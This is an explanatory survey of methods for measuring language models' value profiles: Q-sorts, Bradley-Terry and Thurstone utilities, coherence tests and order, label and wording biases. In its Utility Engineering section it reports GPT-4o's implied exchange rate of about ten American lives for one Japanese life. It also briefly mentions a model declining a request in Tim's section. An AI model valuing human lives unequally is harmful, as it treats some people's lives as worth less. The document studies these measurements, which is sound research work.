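| A short character sketch written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| A value to hold, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

Only the last prompt, which the researchers call a Value Anchor, produced a structure close to the human one in every model. With it, the models also ranked the values in roughly the same order as people do, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first and caring for those close to oneself 18th out of 19 values, while people rank them 16th and first.

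The Value Anchor result is impressive, but it does not show a model's own priorities, because the prompts gave different runs different anchors and so created the variation between respondents that a human sample has naturally. In nearly all the models, the anchored value scored highest and the others scored lower the further they were from it around the circle. The models evidently knew enough about people to work out what else a person devoted to rules would care about.

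The plain prompt's failure is also hard to interpret. Its runs differed very little, so the correlations rested on small random variations. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, gave some values the same score every time, which left no correlation to calculate. People's answers form a circle because people have different priorities, but repeated runs of one model under one prompt may not differ in that way, even if the model's profile is sensible.

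### What distinguishes one model from another

A stable, centred profile may still reveal little about the particular model if most other models have the same one. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separate what models share from what distinguishes them. They split the rating that model $j$ gives item $i$ in repetition $k$ into five parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

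The term $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $\tau_i$ is how far the models as a group rate the item above or below that average, and $\beta_j$ is how far the model's own average rating is above or below $\mu$. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's own deviation on that particular item, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is random noise. In the earlier example with models A and B, $\mu$ is 4.5, the values of $\tau_i$ are +1, +1, 0 and −2, and $\beta_j$ is +0.5 for model A and −0.5 for model B. For every item $\iota_{ij}$ is zero, so the two models differ only in how they use the scale.

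Kriegmair and Wulff applied this to ratings of single words, because they doubt that questionnaires designed for people are valid for models. Ten open models rated up to 107,083 words on 14 qualities, including how concrete, emotionally positive or morally relevant each word is. Each model rated each word five times per quality, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. On average, consensus between the models accounted for 32.1% of the variation and item-specific differences for 16.9%. The item-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. These differences were also systematic, since a model's deviations on 13 of the qualities predicted its deviations on the remaining one better than other models' deviations did.

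This result is compatible with that of the study that attributes most differences between models to bias. A scale score averages many items. Averaging preserves a model's general level $\beta_j$, which is the same for every item, but partly cancels its item-specific deviations. Bias can therefore dominate the scale scores even when there are real differences between the items.

For value profiles, this suggests subtracting both each model's own average and the average of several models for each value. The remainder is specific to the model, but it includes noise unless the researcher averages over repeated samples. It is unknown whether such differences would be large on a 57-item value questionnaire, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether they predict behaviour.

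### Forcing a spread with a Q-sort

A researcher can prevent ratings from crowding at the top by limiting how many high ratings the model may give. In a Q-sort, which psychologists developed to study people's viewpoints, the respondent sorts statements into columns that each have a fixed number of places. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 140 statements about moral values, with Schwartz's 19 narrower values as the framework, and nine columns from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest).

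| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

People sorted the statements into columns on a screen. Each model ranked all 140 statements in one reply, and a program assigned the top eight to +4, the next twelve to +3 and so on. Every respondent's scores have the same average and the same spread, so centring is unnecessary. As with centring, the scores do not show how strongly the respondent holds any value, because eight statements must end up at −4 even if the respondent agrees with all 140.

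Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, ten times at each of two temperatures. At a temperature of 0, the average correlation between repeated sorts was 0.47 for GPT-5.1 and 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, it was 1.00 even at a temperature of 0.7. A correlation of 1.00 could result from very firm priorities or from copying the order of the list each time.

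The study compared the models with 35 people, whose sorts fell into three shared viewpoints. The models' average sorts had little in common with any of these viewpoints. The correlation with the closest one was typically 0.14 and never above 0.33. The study's main measure instead compares how the statements relate to each other in the human viewpoints and in a model's repeated sorts. Agreement was low here too, and the highest rank correlation was 0.18. This measure has the same problem as alpha because it depends on how a model's ten sorts differ. The researchers could not calculate it for the two Qwen models, whose sorts did not differ.

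The results also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under different wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, though they ran each wording only three times. The quotas guaranteed a wide spread of scores in every sort, even though the rankings had little in common.

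## How are forced choices turned into a value profile?

A forced choice shows which of two values a model favors when it would give both the top rating. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons why researchers have moved from rating scales to paired comparisons. Models struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently, and a comparison doesn't need one. Researchers can also ask about each pair in both orders.

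Each forced choice records only which value won and which lost. To get a value profile, the researcher has to turn these results into one score per value.

### From win rates to utilities

The simplest score is a value's win rate, the share of its comparisons in which the model chooses it. This works well when the survey pairs every value with every other equally often. When some pairs are missing, a value's win rate depends on which values it was paired with. Suppose a researcher compares security only with power and hedonism, and universalism only with benevolence. Security could win 80% of its comparisons and universalism only 40%, even if the model would always choose universalism over security.

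Chess players also face different opponents, and the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies their Elo ratings, solves the problem for values too. It gives each option $i$ a number $u_i$, its utility, and assumes that only the difference between two utilities affects the choice. Specifically, the difference equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to choose $i$ than $j$:

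$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = u_i - u_j, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

Two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Because each value has the same utility in every comparison, two values that were never paired can still be compared, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

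### Fitting three values by hand

Suppose a model chooses between benevolence, security and power, 100 times for each pair, with 50 choices in each order.

| Pair | Choices | Odds | Log-odds | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence over security | 75 to 25 | 3 | 1.10 | 73 to 27 |
| Security over power | 80 to 20 | 4 | 1.39 | 79 to 21 |
| Benevolence over power | 90 to 10 | 9 | 2.20 | 91 to 9 |

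If the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the first two log-odds would add up to the third. They add up to 2.49 instead of 2.20, so no three utilities can reproduce the whole table. One way to approximate it is to add up each value's log-odds against the others and divide by the number of values. Benevolence gets (1.10 + 2.20)/3 = 1.1, security gets (−1.10 + 1.39)/3 = 0.1, and power gets (−1.39 − 2.20)/3 = −1.2. Statistical software usually calculates the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, which here are the same to one decimal place.

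The last column shows that these utilities predict the choices well, which is worth checking every time. Suppose the model instead chose benevolence over security, security over power, and power over benevolence, each by 75 to 25. Each value would then have one log-odds of +1.10 and one of −1.10, so all three utilities would be zero. A model that answered at random would get the same profile, but this model has a clear preference in every pair. The difference is visible only in the poor fit, because the utilities predict 50 to 50 where this model chose 75 to 25.

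Another problem is that unanimous choices give infinite log-odds, as when a model chooses benevolence over power 100 times to 0. Researchers can get a finite number by adding half a choice to each side, but then 100 to 0 gives a gap of 5.3 and 20 to 0 gives a gap of 3.7. These gaps differ only because the researcher asked more questions in one case. Current models often choose the same option every time, so large gaps between their utilities are not very reliable.

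### Thurstone's noisy utilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an older method in 1927. In his model, an option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the respondent picks whichever option is higher at that moment. Let $m_i$ be the average utility of option $i$ and $v_i$ its variance. The chance that the respondent picks $i$ over $j$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}$$

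Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If two options' averages are 1 apart, the option with the higher average wins 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5, but only 69% of the time when both are 2.

If every option has the same variance, Thurstone's model gives almost the same results as Bradley-Terry. Giving each option its own variance allows for options that a language model treats unpredictably whatever the alternative, perhaps because their descriptions are vague, but it doubles the number of values to estimate.

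### What the scores can't compare

If we add 5 to each utility in the example, they become 6.1, 5.1 and 3.8. The differences stay the same, so the predicted choices do too. We therefore can't estimate the absolute level from the choices, and by convention the software sets the average, or one of the utilities, to zero. The resulting scores are ipsative, like centred ratings. But a researcher who centres ratings can still use the raw ratings to see how strongly the model endorsed the values overall, while forced choices don't record this.

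This limits comparisons between models, as it does for centred ratings. If benevolence scores 1.1 in model A and 0.6 in model B, A doesn't necessarily value benevolence more. Comparing the gaps between values is safer, such as whether A's choices favour benevolence over power by more than B's do.

Even the gaps between utilities depend on how random the answers are. When a model answers with a single letter, the temperature setting divides the log-odds. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would turn odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, doubling the gap between the two utilities without any change in the model. A model whose utilities are far apart may therefore have stronger preferences than another, or it may just answer more predictably. The order of the values stays the same when the temperature changes.

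### *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known use of forced choices on language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models have coherent value systems that emerge as they become more capable. They asked about events rather than Schwartz's values, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". Each prompt presented two of these, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and required the reply "A" or "B". They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

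A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. By default, the method uses only $2N\log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ outcomes, which here is roughly 9,000, or 7% of the total. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fits Thurstone's model to the answers. It then selects pairs whose outcomes have similar average utilities and have appeared in few comparisons so far, collects answers for those, and fits Thurstone's model again. This saves questions because asking whether a language model prefers a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact would reveal little.

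Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, and combined the answers. A model that always says "A" therefore counts as choosing each outcome half the time, which they interpret as indifference. For example, GPT-4o always picked "A" when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Combining the two orders also made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

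To test for coherence, they checked whether the fitted utilities could predict the preferred outcome in pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

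These results are hard to explain if a model's preferences are random. They are weaker evidence that coherence comes from scale, because the models with higher MMLU scores differed from the others in training as well as size, and a correlation across 23 models can't separate the two effects.

Mazeika and colleagues also report signs that the utilities do more than summarise answers. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, instead of A/B questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the hidden states of larger models, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads the text.

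*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) reports similar figures for a newer model. GPT-5.1 compared 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave, choosing ten times between the two in each of the 10,296 possible pairs. Its choices were free of cycles in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three descriptions, and Thurstone's model matched 92.79% of its preferences. But the descriptions were grouped in threes, in which one embodied a teaching principle, one was neutral and one contradicted the principle. About two thirds of the pairs therefore combined different kinds of description, and a model could order many of those just by telling good teaching from bad.

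### Exchange rates need more than a ranking

The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between human lives. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues collected utilities for different quantities $N$ of the same good $X$, such as lives in one country, and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

"Utility Engineering" then calculated which quantities of two goods had the same utility for a model. The results implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

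A ranking alone could not produce such a figure, because it depends on the distances between utilities, which depend on the assumptions about noise. The logarithm also turns small errors in utility into large errors in the exchange rate. If $b_X$ shifts by $\delta$, the exchange rate changes by a factor of $e^{\delta/a_X}$. With a slope of 0.5, a shift of 0.45 would change the number of lives by a factor of about 2.5. Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates shifted by a similar factor, 2.47 at the median, when they placed the question in a task such as writing a news article, although the broad order of the outcomes held. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that one life is worth ten others.

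### Making one option better

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices might still fail to predict new choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT), tests this by improving one of the options. Suppose a model prefers A to B. If A⁺ has more of whatever makes A good, the model should also prefer A⁺ to B. A model that prefers A⁺ to A and A to B, but B to A⁺, has circular preferences.

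They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder starts with a person who feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, has the original outcome of a person who is happy for ten minutes in the middle, and ends with someone happier than ever before. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether their order was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

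Each model then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements from other ladders' neighbouring topics, 20 times per pair, with the order balanced. The seven win rates for a ladder against one fixed statement, one per step, form a curve. The main measure is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model has 3,000 curves.

The researchers tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning. When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they chose between the steps and the fixed statements, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. In one example from the MINT lab's slides, *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 chose between human happiness and saving an alligator from death. It became less likely to choose happiness from the third step to the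 fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Ajavi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but it had little effect on Opus and Nemotron and made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that small models' results are hard to interpret because developers often train these models on the output of larger ones.

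Their measure is very strict. A single dip, even from 50% to 48%, fails the whole curve, and so does a fall from 90% to 80%, although the model still prefers the same option. The 40.5% of curves that fail are therefore not all cycles. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, would pass on only 61% of its curves. Better versions still generally won more often, and a model's choices on some pairs predicted its choices on others well. The two studies' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Models follow a rough order that predicts most of their choices, but it has enough exceptions that we can't rely on it for any particular comparison.

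The measure is also lenient toward flat curves. A model that always answers "A" would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every step and so get a perfect score. This may have helped Opus, whose average curve was nearly flat. A separate statistical test found a clear upward trend in only 58.0% of Opus's curves with reasoning and 63.5% without, the two lowest figures in the study.

Consistency also varied by topic. With reasoning, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which is plausible. But the wording of a few statements could also explain the difference, because only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

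### Ranking 3,302 values from slanted questions

Forced choices can also be inferred from replies written in ordinary prose. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), a LessWrong post by a researcher who signs as Tim, fits a Bradley-Terry model to such replies. The data come from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote 43,960 user requests that each involve two values. In one, a volunteer on a police case asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details and suggested contacting a cybercrime unit. An automated grader gave the reply 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so legal justice wins that comparison.

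Many of these requests lean towards one of the two values. The one about the hard drive stresses the victims and the time limit for prosecution, which favours legal justice. If one value benefits from such wording more often than another, it will rank too high. Tim therefore adds a term for the slant. A simple form of such a model is

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = u_i - u_j + b\,s$$

where $s$ is +1 if the request favours value $i$ and −1 if it favours $j$, and $b$ is the strength of the effect. If $b$ is 1 and the two values have equal utilities, the favoured one wins 73% of the time. Without the extra term, the fit would attribute this advantage to the value itself. A single $b$ assumes that all requests are equally slanted, which is unlikely to be quite true. Researchers can use the same kind of term for a preference for the first option in a list.

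To test the rankings, Tim fitted the model to a random 90% of the requests, predicted the winners in the remaining 10%, and repeated this 50 times. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. The data are sparse, with each of the 3,302 values appearing in about 27 requests on average, but this can't explain why some models were so much more predictable than others.

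GPT-4o's result is the most revealing, because its choices in *Utility Engineering* were 92.0% predictable. The studies differ in almost everything else, including the options, the number of comparisons and the use of a grader, so we shouldn't treat coherence as a fixed property of a model. A model can rank kayaks, money and disasters consistently without consistently ranking thousands of loosely defined values in conversation.

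In the post, Grok-4's score for "dramatic craft" is 7.10 above its score for "narrative restraint", which implies that it would choose dramatic craft in 99.9% of contests between the two. For GPT-4.1 mini, the gap is 1.73, which implies a rate of 85%. Both models favour dramatic craft, and Grok-4 does so more predictably, but this doesn't show that Grok-4 cares more about it.

In a small follow-up, Tim had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models on 20 pairs of values. The models favored the higher-ranked value more often than chance. But rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values did not reduce refusals overall.

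### Coherent choices without values

A program that always picks the option whose description comes first in the alphabet would be more coherent than GPT-4o by these tests, even though its choices don't reflect any values. The choices would contain no cycles and would stay the same if the researcher reversed the order of the options, and a set of utilities could predict every one of them.

Some checks would detect a model that chose between options alphabetically. *Utility Engineering* includes translations of the questions into seven languages, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained strongly correlated across them. An alphabetical rule would produce different preferences when the questions were translated into Chinese. It would also fail on MINT's ladders, because happier outcomes don't come earlier in the alphabet.

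Other rules would be much harder to detect. A program that picked the description with the more positive wording would give similar answers in every language, and its scores would probably rise at every step of the happiness ladder. A language model could also have learned which of two events people usually describe as better, and give that answer regardless of how it would act itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models increasingly resemble each other, which they suspect comes from overlapping training text. We would expect this resemblance if the models had absorbed the same common opinions, whether or not those opinions guide anything besides their answers to such questions.

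If researchers can predict a model's utilities from its hidden states, those states contain information about the utilities, but that information might not affect the model's choices. To show that it does, researchers would have to alter the part of the hidden states that carries it and see whether the choices change.

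## Which biases shape the answers, and how large are they?

A model's answer can depend on things unrelated to the values being surveyed, such as which option comes first, which letter labels it, or whether the wording encourages a yes. These biases push answers in a consistent direction, so repeated sampling doesn't average them out.

### Separating position from label

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option for its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to pick it for its letter or number. They are hard to tell apart because surveys nearly always label the options in alphabetical order, so the first option is also option A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on what teachers need to know. The researchers moved the correct answer to each of the four places in turn and found that some models avoided option D, but they note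 that their design can't show whether the models avoided the letter or the last place.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues solved this by randomising the order and the letters independently. A question with two options then has four layouts. Suppose a model chooses between security and hedonism 100 times in each layout.

| Layout | Security's place and letter | Choices of security |
|---|---|---|
| A. Security, B. Hedonism | First, A | 85 |
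| B. Security, A. Hedonism | First, B | 44 |
| B. Hedonism, A. Security | Second, A | 78 |
| A. Hedonism, B. Security | Second, B | 32 |

On average, this model picks security 81.5% of the time when security is labeled A and 38% when it is labeled B, a difference of 43.5 points. It picks security 64.5% of the time when security is listed first and 55% when it is listed second, a difference of only 9.5 points. A researcher who kept the letters in alphabetical order would see only the top and bottom rows, and could not tell whether the letter or the position caused the gap between 85% and 32%.

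The Bradley-Terry model can include both effects, each with a term like the one Tim used for slanted requests:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = u_i - u_j + b_{\text{pos}}\,s_{\text{pos}} + b_{\text{lab}}\,s_{\text{lab}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is +1 if option $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second, and $s_{\text{lab}}$ is +1 if its letter is A and −1 if it is B. The choices in the table give a utility difference of about 0.5, a position effect of 0.25 and a label effect of 1. If the first option is always labelled A, $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{lab}}$ are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects.

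Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this test on five families of base models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, with 3,000 random layouts per question. The models showed both biases on most questions, but label bias was more common. Position bias shrank more than label bias as models got larger, and label bias remained widespread at every size.

Models may favour "A" because it so often begins an English sentence. When the letter B was replaced with I, which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to favouring I. With letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, label bias fell somewhat, but position bias rose substantially. Choosing more neutral letters therefore doesn't solve the problem, because models without a strong cue from the letter rely more on the order of the options.

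Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also concluded in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that labels are the main cause. In their account, a model gives some letters more probability than others before the content of the options has any effect. They found that position bias was less regular and depended on the model and the task.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for this conclusion in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved the letters to different positions, the bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters, their measure of it fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model. But a model without letters has to answer with the text of an option, so some of the drop may come from the change in how answers are read. The letters also can't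 explain all of Falcon's bias, since 13.7 remained without them.

Not every model prefers A. Didenko and colleagues report these figures from the same study for 1,000 questions on which an unbiased model would pick each letter about equally often.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

If a value survey always listed the benevolent option as A, a bias of this size could make LLaMA-30B look 12 points more benevolent than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if the two models had the same values. If the benevolent option were always C, GPT-3.5 Turbo would look 10 points more benevolent.

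### What remained after shuffling the options

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also asked how much of the difference between models survives once the order of the options is random. Their 43 models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and answered 25 census questions. To measure how evenly a model spreads its answers over $k$ options, they used normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln k}$$

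An even split gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and putting all the probability on one answer gives 0. For people, the value varies widely between questions. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months.

With the options in their standard order, the entropy, or spread, of a base model's answers was nearly the same on every question but higher for larger models, so it depended more on the model than on the question. Every model favoured the letter A, and models trained as assistants did so about as strongly as base models. Many models with a few billion parameters or fewer gave the same letter almost every time, which is close to position lock, where a model gives the same letter under both orders of the options.

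The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The differences between base models almost disappeared, and their entropy was close to 1 on every question. As in *Utility Engineering*, after averaging, a model that nearly always says "A" chooses each of two options about half the time. The apparent differences in the populations these models represented came mostly from how strongly each model preferred certain letters or positions.

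After this correction, assistant models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the US population's census answers. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This result also offers a simpler explanation for some earlier findings about whose opinions models reflect. A model that splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group of people is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same surveys, these groups' answers were closer to an even split than those of the other political, income and religious groups.

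The census questions are an odd test of whether content matters. They ask about "this person" without saying who it is, so an even split between male and female is a sensible answer. The researchers found the same pattern in opinion surveys totaling about 3,800 questions, which weakens this objection. But order-balanced answers from newer models may not also be close to random. GPT-4o's order-balanced choices in *Utility Engineering* were highly predictable, which would be impossible if the content of the options had no effect.

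Most of this early evidence also comes from first-token probabilities, which may exaggerate the bias. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that written answers were more robust than these probabilities in some models.

### Order effects in 2026

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports more recent figures from tests of JEV, a product owned by the company TypeSafe. The user supplies a question with a fixed list of answers, and JEV returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. Denney and DiGiuseppe, academics at Leiden University, used it to replicate seven political science studies, one of them DiGiuseppe's own. They concluded that its only clear advantages over ordinary language models are speed and easy-to-read probabilities.

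In DiGiuseppe's study, JEV compared 28,040 pairs of explanations, in Americans' own words, of why interest rates go up or down, and chose the more knowledgeable one in each pair. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and JEV's choice changed with the order in 8.8% of pairs. In another set, where JEV judged which of two statements about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty, its choice changed in 8.5%. When the researchers repeated identical requests from the first set, the choice changed only 1.4% of the time, so random variation can explain only a small part of these reversals.

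Almost all of the reversals happened where JEV was unsure, as this table for the interest-rate explanations shows.

| Probability of JEV's chosen answer | Pairs | Winner changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| Below .50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| .50–.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| .70–.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| .85–.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above .95 | 12,103 | 0.00% |

The probability can be below .50 because JEV could also call the pair equal. The top row contains 20% of the pairs but about 84% of the reversals.

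Denney and DiGiuseppe used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each explanation. The order of the options made little difference to these scores, which had a correlation of .982 between the two orders. This is because a reversal between two nearly equal explanations hardly changes either score, especially when each one also appears in many other comparisons.

A bias that is close to zero on average can still change many individual answers. JEV's average position bias was only 0.3 percentage points on the debt-ceiling pairs, compared with 3.6 points towards the second place on the interest-rate pairs. The reversal rates were still nearly the same, because the bias was towards the first place on some debt-ceiling pairs and towards the second on others, so it mostly cancelled out in the average.

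The correlation may be lower than .982 for value profiles. JEV judged other people's texts, which ranged from ignorant to expert, rather than answering questions about itself. A value survey might compare only ten values, several of which could be about equally important to the model. More of the comparisons would then be like those in the top row, and a few reversals could change the ranking.

The direction of position bias also varies in ordinary language models. Denney and DiGiuseppe compared two models with human raters on 243 pairs of explanations. Their accuracy figures imply that GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, picked the explanation listed first about 20% more often than the raters did, while the open model Qwen3.8-27B picked it about 21% less often. GPT-6 Luna was biased towards the option listed second when it had to say which of two European parties was further to the right.

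Didenko and colleagues cite similarly mixed results. Rupprecht and colleagues found recency bias, a preference for options near the end of a list. Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time under some prompt formats. People's order bias also varies, since they tend to favour early options when they read a list and late options when they hear one. A researcher therefore can't correct a new model's answers by assuming it favours the first option.

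### Biases known from human surveys

Survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question can shift people's answers in predictable directions. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models' answers shift in the same ways. They took opinion questions from Pew polls and changed each one in a way that should produce one of five human biases:

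- **Agreement:** people tend to agree with a leading question, such as one that begins "Wouldn't you agree that".
- **Allow or forbid:** people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.
- **Response order:** people who read a list tend to prefer the options at the top.
- **Opinion floating:** when a scale includes "don't know", some people without an opinion choose it instead of the middle option.
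- **Odd or even scale:** when a scale has no middle option, people who would have chosen it move to the mild options on either side.

The researchers gave nine models both versions of each question, repeating each version 50 times at a temperature of 1. Six were Llama 2 models, three base and three chat. The seventh, Solar, was a version of the largest Llama 2 that another developer had trained to follow instructions. The other two were GPT-3.5 models. The table shows the average change in percentage points for four of the nine models. A positive number means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

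| Bias | Llama 2 7B, base | Llama 2 70B, base | Llama 2 70B, chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +1.9 | +7.3 | +11.1 | +5.5 |
| Allow or forbid | −60.4 | −42.2 | +4.0* | +25.3 |
| Response order | +24.9 | +5.1 | −0.5* | −2.7* |
| Opinion floating | +4.3 | +2.4 | +1.6 | −11.9 |
| Odd or even scale | +1.1* | +12.2 | +26.5 | +25.0 |

\* Not statistically significant.

None of the nine models showed all five biases in the same direction as people, and size did not explain the differences between models in any simple way. On the agreement questions, for example, the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 moved 11.9 points in the opposite direction from people, although the smaller and larger versions both moved in the same direction as people.

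Even when a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, the cause may be different. A model that often picks the middle option has to pick something else when that option is removed, and this alone could produce a high score in the last row. Tjuatja and colleagues also took the human direction of each bias from earlier studies and did not ask people the changed questions, so their results can't show whether a model's bias is larger or smaller than a person's.

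### Typos as a control

As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues added three kinds of typos that people can usually read past without changing their answer: replacing random letters, swapping neighbouring letters, and scrambling the letters inside each word. If a model's answers change when a question is leading but not when it contains typos, the leading wording is a plausible cause. If typos change the answers just as much, the model may be sensitive to any change in the text.

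All nine models reacted significantly to at least some of the typos. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading question raised the share of answers that agreed by 5.5 points. Typos that scrambled the words of the original questions lowered that share by 28.7 points, about five times as much, so we can't say much about this model's tendency to agree.

Training on human feedback seems to have made models less sensitive to the wording changes that affect people and more sensitive to typos. Typos significantly affected both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 in 29 cases. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of them, and 81% larger on average.

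People who are confident in an opinion are less affected by how a question is asked. Tjuatja and colleagues found that in seven of the nine models, the size of the change in answers did not depend on how uncertain the original answers were. JEV's reversals, by contrast, were concentrated in comparisons where its answers were uncertain. The two studies tested different kinds of models and different changes to the questions, so a researcher would have to check whether a particular model's uncertain answers are also its unstable ones.

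These models are all from 2023, and the researchers couldn't include GPT-4 because it rarely gave a valid answer. The exact figures are out of date, but adding typos would still be an easy control in any survey that reports a specific bias.

### Measuring agreement with reversed items

Meyer and colleagues used reversed items to separate a trait from agreement bias, or acquiescence. Their formulas also work with a single statement and its opposite. Suppose a model rates statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) and gives 5 to "Following traditions is important" and 3 to "Following traditions is unimportant". Its content score is 3 + (5 − 3)/2 = 4, so it rates tradition as fairly important. Its agreement tendency is (5 + 3)/2 − 3 = +1, so both answers are one point too high.

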